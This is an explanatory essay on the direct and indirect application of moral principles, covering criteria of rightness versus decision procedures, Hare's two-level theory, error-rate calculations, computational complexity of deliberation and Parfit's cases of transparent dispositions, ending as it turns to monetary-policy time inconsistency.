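# Direct and Indirect Application of Moral Principles: Judging Acts and Choosing Decision Procedures

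## What it means to apply a principle directly or indirectly

A moral principle is a general claim about what people ought to do or what makes one outcome better than another, such as "save the most lives" or "never convict an innocent person". Someone who accepts a principle can use it to choose acts, by asking at each decision which available act it favours and doing that one. They can also use it to choose a way of deciding. A hospital that wants to save the most lives may conclude that its surgeons should work through a checklist before every operation, even though the checklist will occasionally delay a patient who needs surgery at once. The two uses can conflict, and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about what follows when they do. Most of that argument has concerned utilitarianism, the family of views on which morality is ultimately a matter of overall well-being,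 but the problem also arises for other moral views.

### The two applications

A principle's *case-level verdict* is what it implies about one particular choice of act. Act utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if no available act would produce more well-being. To find its verdict, Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, lists the acts open to the agent, say A1 to A7, and ranks the worlds that would result from them, W(A1) to W(A7), by the well-being they contain. If one world ranks highest, the act that leads to it is obligatory. If several tie for first, any act that leads to one of them is right. In either case, every other act is wrong.

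A *decision procedure* is the method by which an agent decides what to do. It may be a calculation, a checklist, a habit or a set of firm convictions; Eggleston even equates a person's decision procedure with her conscience, including her feelings of guilt. A *policy* is only a mapping from situations to acts that someone settles in advance. Every procedure generates a policy, since there is something the agent would do in each situation, but a procedure also takes time, can go wrong, and may be visible to other people. Two friends might keep the same promises, one out of conviction and the other because she recalculates each time and finds that keeping her word is worthwhile. Their policies are identical, but most people would rather rely on the friend with the conviction.

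Direct application uses a principle to select the act in each case. Indirect application uses it to select the procedure, disposition, rule or training that will then select acts. For a principle that ranks outcomes, and an agent who is unsure what will happen, they look like this:

- **Direct:** choose the act with the highest expected value in this situation.
- **Indirect:** choose the procedure whose possession has the highest expected value.

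An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Direct and indirect application use the same standard of value and differ only in what they assess. Adams (1976) pointed out in *Motive Utilitarianism* that act utilitarians apply the test of utility to acts, that rule utilitarians apply it to practices and types of action, and that one can apply it just as directly to motives, as Jeremy Bentham did.

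The word "possession" needs some care because, as Ord (2008) argues in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, we can assess a thing by its consequences only in some role. The best motives for Jane to have may differ from the best motives for her to try to instil in herself, and from the best motives for somebody else to instil in her. For example, being calm may have excellent consequences even if straining to become calm has poor ones.

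Indirect application does not require a second principle. People choose procedures through acts such as training, making resolutions and writing manuals, and a principle about acts covers these too. Ord quotes Derek Parfit's formulation of consequentialism, on which each of us ought to do whatever would make the outcome best. Parfit concluded that we ought to try to cause ourselves to have the best motives that are causally possible for us. So someone who judges acts purely by their results already has a reason to ask which way of deciding would have the best results.

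Principles that do not rank outcomes raise the same question. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, uses the word "aim" broadly enough to cover them: a theory that totally forbids five kinds of act gives each person the aim of never acting in those five ways. A judge whose aim is never to convict an innocent person can ask which rules of evidence would best serve it. The judge needs some such rules, because innocence is not something she can read off the defendant's face. The blog post *Assessing Decision Procedures* (2012) takes up an argument of this kind by the philosopher Fred Feldman. Any plausible moral theory, on his view, gives weight to facts of which an agent may be ignorant, and so needs a practical procedure alongside its theoretical standard. (Whether a prohibition permits trading a few violations now against many later is a further question, and a difficult one.)

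Similar labels have other meanings in the wider literature. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses "direct consequentialism" for the view that an act is right because of its own consequences, and "indirect consequentialism" for the view that it is right because it conforms to rules that have good consequences. Eggleston warns that "indirect utilitarianism" sometimes means rule utilitarianism and sometimes means a version of act utilitarianism. Indirect *application* is neutral between these views about what makes an act right. A person can believe that only an act's own consequences make it right and still apply that belief to the choice of a procedure.

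### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, whether or not anyone consults it. The need to separate it from a decision procedure arose from an old complaint about utilitarianism. F. H. Bradley wrote in 1876 that the theory would impose "an incessant practical casuistry", turning every decision in life into an exercise in moral reckoning. Pettit (2024) presents this complaint alongside utilitarian replies in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*. John Austin denied that any sound utilitarian had ever expected a lover to kiss his mistress with the common good in view. Henry Sidgwick made the more general point that the end that supplies the criterion of rightness need not be "the end at which we consciously aim".

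Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, gave the distinction its modern form. Critics had rejected act utilitarianism because trying to apply it led to practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales replied that they had confused an account of right-making characteristics with a decision-making procedure. The critics' arguments appear at more length in a Polish article, Bales (1973), *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*. In one, a man is drowning, and a bystander sits down to compare the benefits of saving him with those of not saving him. By sitting down, the bystander has in effect decided against the rescue. A stronger argument is meant to show that a consistent act utilitarian could never begin. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B. Calculating which is better is itself an act, C, so the agent must now choose among A, B and C. Weighing those three is another act, D, and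 so on without end.

The regress depends on treating the principle as an instruction to calculate before acting. If the principle is treated as a criterion instead, it ranks A, B and C by what each would bring about, even if nobody ever performs D. The bystander who dives in from habit may well do the highest-ranked act. Bales claimed only that these arguments do not refute act utilitarianism, and he said explicitly that he was not trying to show it is true.

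Askell's *Act utilitarianism* (2017) also holds that act utilitarianism is best understood as a criterion of rightness, and that people who use it as a decision procedure will often get worse results by its own standard. She recommends simpler maxims for everyday tasks, but thinks explicit use of the criterion is more appropriate for large-scale decisions with significant effects. That is sensible, and it means that when to consult the criterion is itself a question to settle by indirect application.

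The agent Eggleston describes values honesty and promise-keeping for their own sakes, and would feel guilty about setting them aside even if she were convinced that doing so would maximize well-being. Eggleston contrasts her with someone shopping for the most delicious tomato, who goes by colour, weight and firmness. The shopper follows these guidelines only because they help in finding good tomatoes, whereas the recommended decision procedure is not just a set of tips for spotting the best act. If the agent's procedure is the best one for her to have, it may sometimes lead her to pass over an act that she herself believes to be best.

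### Rightness given the facts and rightness given the evidence

An act is *objectively* right if it is right given its actual effects, and *subjectively* right if it is right given the agent's evidence about them. (Sidgwick used the terms differently, calling an act "subjectively right" if the agent believes it to be right.) In *Subjective Rightness*, Smith shows why philosophers want both concepts. In one of her cases, a plane has struck a skyscraper and Pete, a security guard, must tell the office workers how to get out. He believes they have a 20 per cent chance of surviving if they take the elevators, which may fail on the way down, and a 50 per cent chance if they take the stairs, because the building may collapse before they escape. He sends everyone to the stairs and they all die, but the elevators keep running long enough that they would have saved everyone. Pete's advice was objectively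 wrong but subjectively right, and Smith suggests that its subjective rightness explains why he is not to blame.

Some philosophers would keep only the subjective notion. Pettit comes close to this view. He assesses a choice by its rationally expected consequences because he thinks a criterion should apply to agents as they stand when they choose. Bales, by contrast, defended act utilitarianism only as a theory of objective rightness.

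A subjective standard of rightness is still a criterion, not a decision procedure. "An act is right if it has the highest expected value on the agent's evidence" states what makes acts right, and a person can satisfy it by habit, without working out any probabilities. But the choice between objective and subjective rightness affects how often a good procedure will conflict with the principle that justifies it.

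### A rescue crew

Suppose every call to a rescue crew concerns two sites, and the crew can reach only one in time. If it leaves at once, it will save 10 people at the better site or 5 at the worse one. If it stops to study the reports first, it will always identify the better site, but the delay will cut the number it saves there from 10 to 7. The nearer site is the better one in 80 per cent of calls.

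| What the crew does | Nearer site is better (80%) | Farther site is better (20%) | Average saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberates, then drives to the better site | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Drives to the nearer site at once | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Drives to the farther site at once | 5 | 10 | 6 |

Applied to procedures, the principle "save the most lives" supports the nearest-site rule, which saves 9 lives per call, while the alternative saves 7. Over a hundred calls, the rule saves 900 people instead of 700, even though it sends the crew to the worse site in twenty of those calls.

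The two applications conflict in those twenty calls if the case-level verdict concerns objective rightness. In each call the best available act was to drive straight to the farther site, and the only thing stopping the crew was that it did not know this. There is no conflict if the verdict is based on the crew's evidence. The expected value is 9 lives for driving to the nearer site, 7 for deliberating and 6 for driving to the farther site, so driving to the nearer site is subjectively right every time, even when it turns out badly. The crew would be wrong to think that direct application requires it to find out which site is better and then go there. Deliberating is itself one of the options, and here its expected value is lower than that of driving to the nearer site.

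With a small change to the example, the rule conflicts with the principle even when the crew knows which site is better. Suppose that in 5 calls out of 100 the crew learns by radio straight away that the farther site is the better one. Under the plain rule, the crew still goes to the nearer site and saves 5 people when it knows it could save 10. The obvious remedy is to add an exception, so that the crew goes to the nearer site unless it already knows the farther one is better. If the crew applies the exception correctly, it saves 25 more people per hundred calls, 925 in all, and the principle recommends the amended rule.

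But crews allowed to make exceptions might start looking for them. In the other 95 calls, a crew that follows the plain rule saves about 9.2 people on average, and a crew that stops to check saves 7, so each needless check leads to about 2.2 more deaths. If allowing the exception leads to twelve such checks in a hundred calls, spread evenly over those 95, more people die because of it than are saved by it. The plain rule is then the best procedure, even though a crew that follows it will sometimes drive to the nearer site knowing that five more people would live if it drove to the other. Most of the philosophical dispute is about cases with this structure.

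### When the two applications must agree

Direct and indirect application cannot come apart if four conditions hold together:

1. The procedure has no effects except through the acts it produces.
2. The agent carries it out without error or cost.
3. The agent can adopt any procedure whatever.
4. There is only one agent whose procedure is in question.

The reasoning is short. Take a series of separate choices. Let *s* stand for a situation the agent may face, described by what the agent knows in it, and let p(*s*) be its probability. Let EV(*a*, *s*) be the expected value of act *a* in that situation. Under the first two conditions all that matters about a procedure is its policy π, which assigns an act π(*s*) to every situation, and the expected value of having the procedure is

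EV(π) = Σ p(*s*) × EV(π(*s*), *s*),

where the sum runs over all situations. Now suppose that the best policy assigned to some situation an act whose expected value fell short of the best available act by an amount *m*. By the third condition, the agent could adopt a policy that differed in that situation and nowhere else. Its expected value would be higher by p(*s*) × *m*, so the original policy was not the best one. The best policy must therefore pick an act with the highest expected value in every situation that has any chance of arising. The fourth condition ensures that changing the policy changes this agent's acts and nobody else's. The agreement is with the subjective verdict; an agent who lacks information can satisfy all four conditions and still do what is objectively wrong.

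Each of these conditions can fail, and direct and indirect application may then give different answers. When other people can tell how an agent decides, they may trust or exploit that agent before the agent acts. Pettit adds that some goods depend on the disposition behind an act, such as the friendship a person gives by acting out of a friend's concern. When judging consequences takes time or invites mistakes, a cruder method can produce better results, and Sidgwick (1907) thought that people could hardly avoid errors "of considerable magnitude" even in forecasting their own pleasures. When an agent cannot adopt the ideal policy, the best available one may include acts that rank low under the principle, which is why Sidgwick allowed that an imperfect moral rule might still be "the best that they can be got to obey". When many people share a procedure, the rule that is best for all of them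 to follow may forbid what is best for one of them to do, given how the others behave. In a wartime case that Bales takes from Richard Brandt, a Frenchman living in England heats his room to 70 degrees, against a government limit of 50, on the ground that nearly everyone else will comply.

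## Error, bias and the cost of deliberation

The oldest argument for indirect application is that people who calculate in every case calculate badly. They rarely have the information they need, and their own interests can easily bias them. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1838 that those who adopt utility as their standard "can seldom apply it truly except through the secondary principles", and that they need to appeal directly to a first principle when two secondary ones conflict (quoted in *SebastianSchmidt's Quick takes* (2023), which summarises Ord's doctoral thesis, *Beyond action*). Many consequentialists still hold a similar view. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules.

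### Hare's two levels

The British philosopher R. M. Hare turned this idea into a two-level theory of moral thinking, mainly in work he published in 1976 and 1981. At the *intuitive* level, people follow moral rules they have learned and feel bound by. At the *critical* level, they reason as an act utilitarian would, from the consequences of their options.

Hare described two imaginary extremes. The "archangel" has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. In an unfamiliar situation it can survey the consequences of every possible act at once and frame a principle to fit, so it doesn't need a stock of rules. The "prole" has the human weaknesses to an extreme degree and cannot think critically at all. It must always rely on rules, which have to be simple enough to remember and quick to use. Hare thought that each of us resembles both, to a degree that varies with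 the person and the occasion.

The theory therefore has to include an account of when to leave the intuitive level. One occasion is when rules conflict, as when keeping a promise to meet a friend would mean leaving an injured stranger by the road. Another is when a case is so unusual that the ordinary rules may not fit it. People also need critical thinking to choose the rules, which they can do long before any particular case arises.

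David McNaughton objected that nobody can compartmentalise their thinking in this way. Other critics add that a person who knows her rules are only guidelines will feel less guilt about breaking them than someone who thinks breaking them is wrong in itself. Hare replied that two-level thinking must be possible because he did his own moral thinking that way. His reply may show that one person can engage in both kinds of thinking, but it doesn't show that he can stay at the intuitive level when he has a strong motive for leaving it, which the theory also requires. Someone who moved up a level whenever it suited him might sincerely give the same report.

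### Errors that favour the person deciding

If people's mistakes about consequences were random, some would lead them to break good rules and others to keep bad ones. The argument for rules is stronger if the mistakes mostly favour breaking them. For example, Parfit says that people who want someone dead find it easy to believe, falsely, that the death would make the outcome better. He concludes that it would be better if we were strongly disposed not to kill, even when we believe that killing would make the outcome better, unless we believe it would be very much better. He makes similar but weaker claims about deception and coercion.

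Smaller temptations work in the same way. In a 2023 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord imagined a guest who decides that a friend's possession would create more happiness if he had it himself, and takes it as he leaves. Ord thinks that people who calculated case by case would also tend to favour people like themselves over those in greater need. The interview was partly about Sam Bankman-Fried, a committed utilitarian whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had collapsed the year before, and whom a jury later convicted of fraud. Ord said that he did not know what had motivated Bankman-Fried. If Bankman-Fried was not trying to do the most good when he took the money, his case is little evidence that such calculation is dangerous.

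Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gave the argument an evolutionary form in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggests that humans may have evolved to challenge corrupt rulers in the sincere belief that they themselves are morally superior, and then to be corrupted by power without planning to be, because ancestors who behaved this way had more descendants. If so, a person's impression that seizing power would benefit the tribe is poor evidence that it would. Yudkowsky compares such a person to a program running on "corrupted hardware" and recommends the seemingly paradoxical rule that, for the good of the tribe, one should not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He words the rule with "would" rather than "would seem to" because a would-be ruler can always answer that in his case the benefit is real.

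Yudkowsky then considers the case in which pushing one innocent person in front of a train will certainly save five others. He offers the reply that a human being can never be as certain as the example requires, but calls it a dodge, since the world can force terrible choices on people. His rule follows from applying consequentialism to a particular kind of agent, and he would not extend it to a society of artificial intelligences that estimated consequences accurately. He regarded the tendency to be corrupted by power as a specific biological adaptation and expected a well-designed artificial intelligence to lack it. One reader answered that corrupted humans would be programming it.

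He also imagines minds with the opposite fault, which overestimate the harm their self-serving acts do to others. They would hardly dare to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen, and they would need a rule telling them to benefit themselves even when it seemed to harm the tribe. The choice of a rule for an agent therefore depends on which kinds of mistakes it tends to make and how bad each kind is.

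### A calculation with an error rate

Suppose an agent is considering breaking a rule against deception. Keeping the rule counts as zero. If the agent is right that deception would be best, breaking the rule gains 10, and if the agent is wrong it loses 100, perhaps because the lie destroys a valuable relationship. Let *p* be the probability that a judgment in favour of breaking the rule is correct. The expected result of acting on the judgment is

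10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 100.

At 80 per cent accuracy this comes to −12. Breaking the rule is worthwhile only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In general, for a gain *G* and a loss *L*, accuracy must exceed *L*/(*L* + *G*). This result holds even for an unbiased agent, who is right four times out of five but loses ten times as much from each mistake as they gain from each success.

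The agent's judgments in favour of breaking the rule can be much less accurate than its judgments overall, and their accuracy is what matters here. Suppose the agent considers lying on 1,000 occasions, and lying would be best on 50 of them. The agent judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, whether or not lying would be best. It will therefore approve of lying on 45 of the 50 occasions when lying would be best, and on 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 140 judgments in favour of lying are correct, about 32 per cent, and acting on them has an average result of about −65. Even an agent who judged correctly 99 per cent of the time would do better never to lie. It would need to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time for lying on its own judgment to be better than never lying.

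If acts like murder and the seizure of power are very rarely for the best, most people who think they have found an exception will be wrong, even if their judgment is generally good. A motive to find exceptions makes such errors more common. This helps to explain why the strictest rules concern these acts.

### The agent who knows its error rate

These calculations are hard to use as an argument for rules, because each one applies the principle to a particular act. An agent may conclude that lying would be best, but know that such conclusions are right 80 per cent of the time. It can then work out that lying has an expected result of −12, and tell the truth. Direct application gives the same answer here as the rule. Fallibility alone therefore does not make direct and indirect application diverge, provided that the agent can allow for it when deciding.

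Bias may prevent the agent from doing so. Suppose that under temptation it thinks the present case is clearer than most and puts its accuracy at 95 per cent, when the true figure is still 80. Lying then appears to have an expected result of 4.5, so the agent lies, and over many such occasions it loses an average of 12 per lie. Instructing it to correct for its bias does not help if the bias also affects the correction. Yudkowsky considered the suggestion that someone could redo the calculation to account for the corrupted hardware, and asked why anyone should think this further reasoning was immune from corruption. He also noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethical rules argue for making them looser, not stricter. This is an impression from his own conversations, but it suggests a reasonable test, which is to check whether the corrections go in both directions, as unbiased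 ones should.

Even so, the rule need not conflict with what the principle implies given the agent's evidence. Parfit defines subjective rightness by what a person "believes, or ought to believe" about the effects of an act. The tempted agent believes that lying has a positive expected value, but given its record, it ought to believe that the value is negative. If subjective rightness depends on what the agent ought to believe, the principle requires it to tell the truth in this case, and the rule protects it from misapplying the principle. The rule and the principle conflict only if, on some occasions, the evidence really does favour breaking the rule and the agent would still do better over time with a rule that forbids doing so.

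### Exceptions and emergencies

Such occasions arise because some cases are clearer than others. Take 100 occasions on which the agent judges that breaking the rule would be best. In 25 of them, the evidence is clear enough to make the judgment 99 per cent reliable, and breaking the rule has an expected value of 8.9. In the other 75, the evidence is less clear, the judgment is only 80 per cent reliable, and breaking the rule has an expected value of −12. The ideal rule is "keep to the rule except in clear cases". An agent who applied the exception perfectly would gain 222.5 over the 100 occasions.

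Each murky case that the agent mistakes for a clear one reduces this gain by 12. The exception is still just worth having with 18 such mistakes, but does more harm than good with 19. So if the agent would mistake more than about a quarter of the murky cases for clear ones, the rule without the exception is better. As with the rescue crew, the best rule the agent can reliably follow will then sometimes go against the agent's own evidence.

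An exception therefore works only as well as the agent can recognise the cases it covers. "Unless the building is on fire" is a much safer exception than "unless it is really important", because few people can talk themselves into seeing a fire. Hare's permission to think critically in highly unusual cases has the same weakness as the second exception, because people with a strong motive will often find their own circumstances unusual.

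Adding weight to the rule may not be enough either, because an agent who exaggerates the benefits of breaking it can exaggerate them enough to outweigh it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described how a rule can instead work as an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, an employee who accepts a firm's ban on gifts leaves the attractions of a gift out of her decision rather than weighing them against the ban. Rocchè, in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, treats both obedience to authority and rule-governed decision as parts of an indirect theory, and suggests that this may help explain why people find it hard to embrace the ideal of the rule of law.

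An absolute rule can forbid the better act in an emergency. If breaking the rule would gain 1,000 and a mistake would still lose only 100, breaking it is worthwhile when the agent has more than a 9 per cent chance of being right. This supports Parfit's view that even a strong disposition against killing should give way when the outcome seems very much better. But the agent also has to estimate the gain, and one that mistakes a gain of 10 for a gain of 1,000 will break the rule when it should not. Parfit's threshold works well if people are less prone to deceive themselves about enormous benefits than about modest ones. That seems plausible for private grudges, but less so for people who think that the fate of a country or a great cause depends on them. Ord warned in an earlier book that when "something immensely important is at stake", people feel licensed to do whatever it takes.

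Yudkowsky, who generally favours strict rules, discusses a Second World War emergency in which Knut Haukelid and three others boarded a Norwegian ferry to sink it and its cargo of heavy water for the German nuclear programme. A watchman discovered them, believed their story that they were escaping the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him but decided this might endanger the mission, so he thanked him and shook his hand. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thinks Germany would very probably have failed to build a bomb anyway, but says he cannot condemn Haukelid's decision. He is also unsure whether he can endorse rules that bind a person in every possible state of knowledge.

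A better approach to emergencies may be to settle in advance, in observable terms, what counts as one, and to require a second opinion. Yudkowsky says that people should not wait until they are strongly tempted before asking whether they know better than their own ethics. As for the second opinion, suppose there is initially an even chance that breaking the rule is best, and that two people, each right 80 per cent of the time, judge the case independently. If both favour breaking the rule, the probability that they are right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 per cent. That is above the 91 per cent threshold, and the expected result of breaking the rule rises from −12 to about 3.5. A friend who shares the agent's motives adds much less, since the two are likely to make the same mistakes.

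### Problems too large to calculate

Deliberation has downsides even for an unbiased agent, as it did for the rescue crew. Ord gives the example of someone who asks each morning which breakfast cereal would make her happiest, and then whether chewing it more slowly would make her happier still. She will probably end up less happy than if she had just eaten breakfast.

Computational complexity theory offers a precise way to study how much work deliberation takes. It classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the problems get bigger. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies it to moral theories and introduces it with the example of a salad bar. A customer can score each ingredient for taste and take every one that scores above some threshold. This is quick, because it requires only one check per ingredient. But ingredients interact. Sun-dried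 tomatoes and pineapple may each score above 9 out of 10 and taste terrible together. To be sure of finding the best salad, the customer has to consider every combination, and with *n* ingredients there are 2ⁿ − 1 of them. Thirty ingredients give 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and imagining the taste of one per second would take about 34 years.

The same arithmetic applies to a relief agency that must choose among 30 projects, if each project can help or hinder the others. Faster computers only postpone the difficulty, because every additional project doubles the number of combinations. At a billion combinations per second, 50 projects would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke mistakenly gives 37 billion years for 60 ingredients at this speed.) The salad problem is *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient general method for solving it would also solve many other problems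 for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

These limits concern calculation, not missing facts. The agency might know the value of every combination it examined and still be unable to examine enough of them. Its evidence may therefore determine which choice has the highest expected value even though the agency has no practical way to identify that choice. Hare's archangel, who surveys every consequence at once, would have to be more than a cleverer human being, because solving problems of this kind would require powers that probably no physical computer could have.

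Stenseke finds similar obstacles in planning a series of acts, working out what causes what, predicting other agents and learning from experience, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This conclusion applies only to perfection, and complexity results usually describe the hardest cases of a problem. Many real choices are far easier, and a nearly optimal set of projects may be quick to find. The results also do not always favour rules over calculation. Stenseke finds that theories based on duties and virtues generate intractable problems too, for instance when an agent has to check whether a general rule applies or what follows from a set of rules. The results do support settling for an option that is good enough and available in time instead of demanding the best one. This compromise also affects the choice of reward functions for machines with limited computing power.

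### Choosing a procedure also takes a procedure

If deliberation takes time and effort, an agent has to decide how much of it to do, which itself requires deliberation. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, examines the advice to decide in whatever way leads to the best outcome, and notes that following it might mean giving up calculation altogether. But someone has to work out which way is best. If she calculates, she relies on a method she has reason to distrust, and if she uses another method, she needs a reason for choosing it.

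*On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (Lin 2014) presents this as a problem for decisions in general. Before choosing, a person can ask whether she has considered enough alternatives and which decision rule to apply. These are decisions too, and she has to make them in some way. In daily life people stop after a few steps at most, and the problem is to explain why it is rational to stop. Bales escaped a similar regress by treating the principle as a criterion, but that does not help here, because an agent who does not know how the criterion ranks the available procedures still has to start with one of them.

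Part of the answer is that nobody can put off choosing. Time passes while a person wonders how to decide, so at every moment she is either acting or continuing to deliberate. She can do whichever seems better to her at that moment, without first completing an infinite series of reflections. This explains how she can stop deliberating, but it does not guarantee that she stops at a good point. An impatient person, for example, may stop too early.

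It also helps that the stakes often fall as the questions become more abstract. Suppose an organisation will make 1,000 similar decisions, and a better procedure would gain 2 on each, or 2,000 in total. A study that costs 500 and identifies the better procedure is worthwhile. If the only remaining question is how to run the study more cheaply, the answer can save at most 500, so that question deserves less effort, and working out how to investigate it deserves even less. The argument fails if a different kind of study might lead the organisation to a different procedure, because the choice of study then matters as much as the choice of procedure.

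Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, considers a related regress, in which a person is unsure which decision theory is correct, then unsure which theory to use for handling that uncertainty, and so on. A fixed point is a value that stays the same when she goes up another level. For example, suppose two decision theories assign an act values of 10 and 2. Two higher-order theories take weighted averages of these values. One gives three-quarters of the weight to the higher value and the other gives three-quarters to the lower, which produces 8 and 4. Averaging again with the same weights produces 7 and 5, then 6.5 and 5.5. The difference halves at each level, and the values approach 6. But if one higher-order theory gave all its weight to the higher value and the other gave all its weight to the lower, the values would stay at 10 and 2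 at every level.

Even someone who knows when to stop deliberating may choose a bad procedure. The consequences can be worse than those of a single bad act, because a mistaken rule repeats its mistake in every case it covers. The biases that distort choices of acts can also distort choices of rules. Legislators may write rules that favour themselves, and one reader of Yudkowsky's objected that people's upbringing may place "Never question our noble leader" among the rules they feel least able to break. But choosing rules has advantages, because a person can do it when she is not under temptation and does not yet know which side of the rule she will be on, and she can consult other people and a record of past cases. How far she should trust a rule over her own judgment in a particular case depends on whether she chose it under such conditions and whether anyone has checked how well it works.

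## When others respond to how an agent decides

An agent who never miscalculates can still do badly by always choosing the best act, because other people may find out how the agent decides and help, refuse or threaten accordingly before the agent acts. Parfit distinguishes this problem from incompetence. A man who steals whenever he thinks he will get away with it may often get caught, but the fault lies in his bad judgment. Parfit is more interested in people who always choose the act that is best by their own standard and would still be better off with a different disposition.

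### The stranded driver

In Parfit's example about self-interest, a man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers her a large reward for taking him home. He has no money with him, so he would have to pay when they arrive. The man is "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He is also "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives him away when he lies. Once he is home, he will have nothing to gain by paying. He knows he won't pay, and the stranger can tell, so he spends the night in the desert. If he had been trustworthy, he would have got home and thought the lift well worth the price.

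Parfit argues that the man cannot simply decide, there and then, to keep his promise. The decision would be in his interest, since the stranger would see that he meant it, but a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. The man can foresee that once he is home, he will already have had the lift and paying would only cost him money. To decide sincerely, he would have to believe that he will pay, and so believe that he is sometimes self-denying. That belief is true only if he already has a different disposition; otherwise, he will not pay once he is home.

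He could get home without changing his character if he could leave a deposit, such as a watch worth more than the reward. Paying on arrival would then be the best thing for him to do, because he would want the watch back. A legally enforceable contract would have the same effect. These devices change the consequences of the act, so that direct application gives the right answer. Without them, he has to be a different sort of person. Parfit mentions that people can alter their motives by forming habits, changing their work or reading certain books, but these methods are too slow for someone already at the roadside, so he needed to apply his principle to his own dispositions long before the car broke down.

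The example depends heavily on transparency. As Parfit points out, it may be better still to look trustworthy and break promises in secret. Someone who does this will still keep most of his promises, because breaking them openly would ruin his reputation. Being trustworthy and only appearing so lead to different acts only when he can break a promise undetected or no longer needs his reputation. Parfit therefore assumes that nobody can lie convincingly, perhaps because someone has invented cheap and accurate lie detectors. He thinks the conclusions may apply to actual people because people are transparent to some degree.

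### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

In another of Parfit's cases, based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, an agent protects himself by becoming unable to respond to reasons. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to start shooting the man's children one by one unless he opens his safe and hands over the gold within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car. If the man refuses, the robber may shoot one child to show that he is serious.

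The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some before the robber can stop him. Soon he is reeling around the room, asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and asks him to go on. Nothing the robber does can now make him open the safe. The robber also has less reason to kill him, since a man in this state is less likely to note the number of the getaway car. The man might hurt himself or the children before the drug wears off, but he has no gun, and this risk is much smaller than the one he has escaped.

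The drug works only because the robber can see its effects. If the man had secretly become indifferent to threats while still looking frightened, the robber would have kept threatening him. A government that announces it will never pay ransoms hopes to deter kidnappers in a similar way, since they have less reason to take a hostage if they expect no money. The policy does good by preventing kidnappings, but officials have to carry it out after someone has been taken, when paying may well be the only way to save the hostage's life.

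The philosopher David Gauthier argued that acting on a disposition can be rational because having the disposition is rational. Parfit rejects this conclusion, but on either view the man was right to take the drug.

### A doctor who needs a lift

An agent who cares about everyone can face the stranded driver's problem. Suppose a doctor's car breaks down on the way to a remote clinic, and reaching the clinic would do 1,000 units of good. A passing driver wants a fare, which the doctor can pay only later. By then, paying the fare would do 100 units less good than spending the money on medicine, even counting the driver's disappointment. An "unbound" doctor, who always does what is best, will not pay, while a "trustworthy" doctor would keep her promise to pay.

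Drivers try to judge which kind of doctor they have met. They are right with probability *p*, and they give a lift only to those they think will pay. The trustworthy doctor gets her lift with probability *p* and then pays, so her expected result is 900*p*. The unbound doctor gets one only when the driver misjudges her, and her expected result is 1,000(1 − *p*). Being trustworthy is better if

900*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* > 10/19, or about 53 per cent.

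Drivers need to be right only slightly more often than a coin toss, because the lift is worth so much more than the fare. If the fare were 500 units, they would need to be right two-thirds of the time, and if it were 900, about 91 per cent of the time. For a lift worth *V* and a fare of *C*, the threshold is *V*/(2*V* − *C*).

This formula assumes that drivers misjudge both kinds of doctor equally often. Without that assumption, the trustworthy doctor does better if the unbound one gets fewer than 90 per cent as many lifts. Where kind drivers pick up nearly everybody, being trustworthy loses 100 units on almost every trip and brings few extra lifts. How accurately people read character therefore matters only to the extent that they act on their judgements.

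In this example, the argument that the two applications must agree fails because it held the probability of each situation fixed while the agent's policy changed. Here the policy affects how often the doctor arrives at the clinic owing money. If drivers are right 80 per cent of the time, the trustworthy doctor arrives on 80 trips out of 100 and the unbound doctor on 20. On each arrival, keeping the money is better by 100 units. But a doctor known to reason this way arrives 60 fewer times, and each arrival is worth 900 even after she has paid.

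The doctor's good intentions do not solve the problem, because the driver wants something else. A driver who cared only about the patients would drive her for free and tell her to buy medicine with the fare. Two charities with different causes can have the same problem. Suppose one offers to lend its staff for the other's spring campaign if the other will return the favour in autumn. If each believes that its own work is always more valuable, the first will expect the second to find a good reason to keep its staff when autumn comes, so it will not lend its own, and neither campaign will get any help.

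Other people's responses also limit which exceptions an agent can allow. Suppose drivers will take anyone who is at least 95 per cent likely to pay. If dire emergencies arise on one trip in fifty, the doctor can be disposed to break her promise in them and still get a lift. If she counts something as an emergency on one trip in ten, she will not get one. She might recognise every emergency correctly and still have to give up some worthwhile exceptions, because the drivers respond to how often she would break her promise.

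### A central bank that surprises nobody

Economists have analyzed a similar problem in monetary policy. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government with good aims and accurate information can make things worse by choosing the best available policy at each date. This problem is called *time inconsistency* because the best policy to promise in advance is no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out. Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the case of inflation in 1983.

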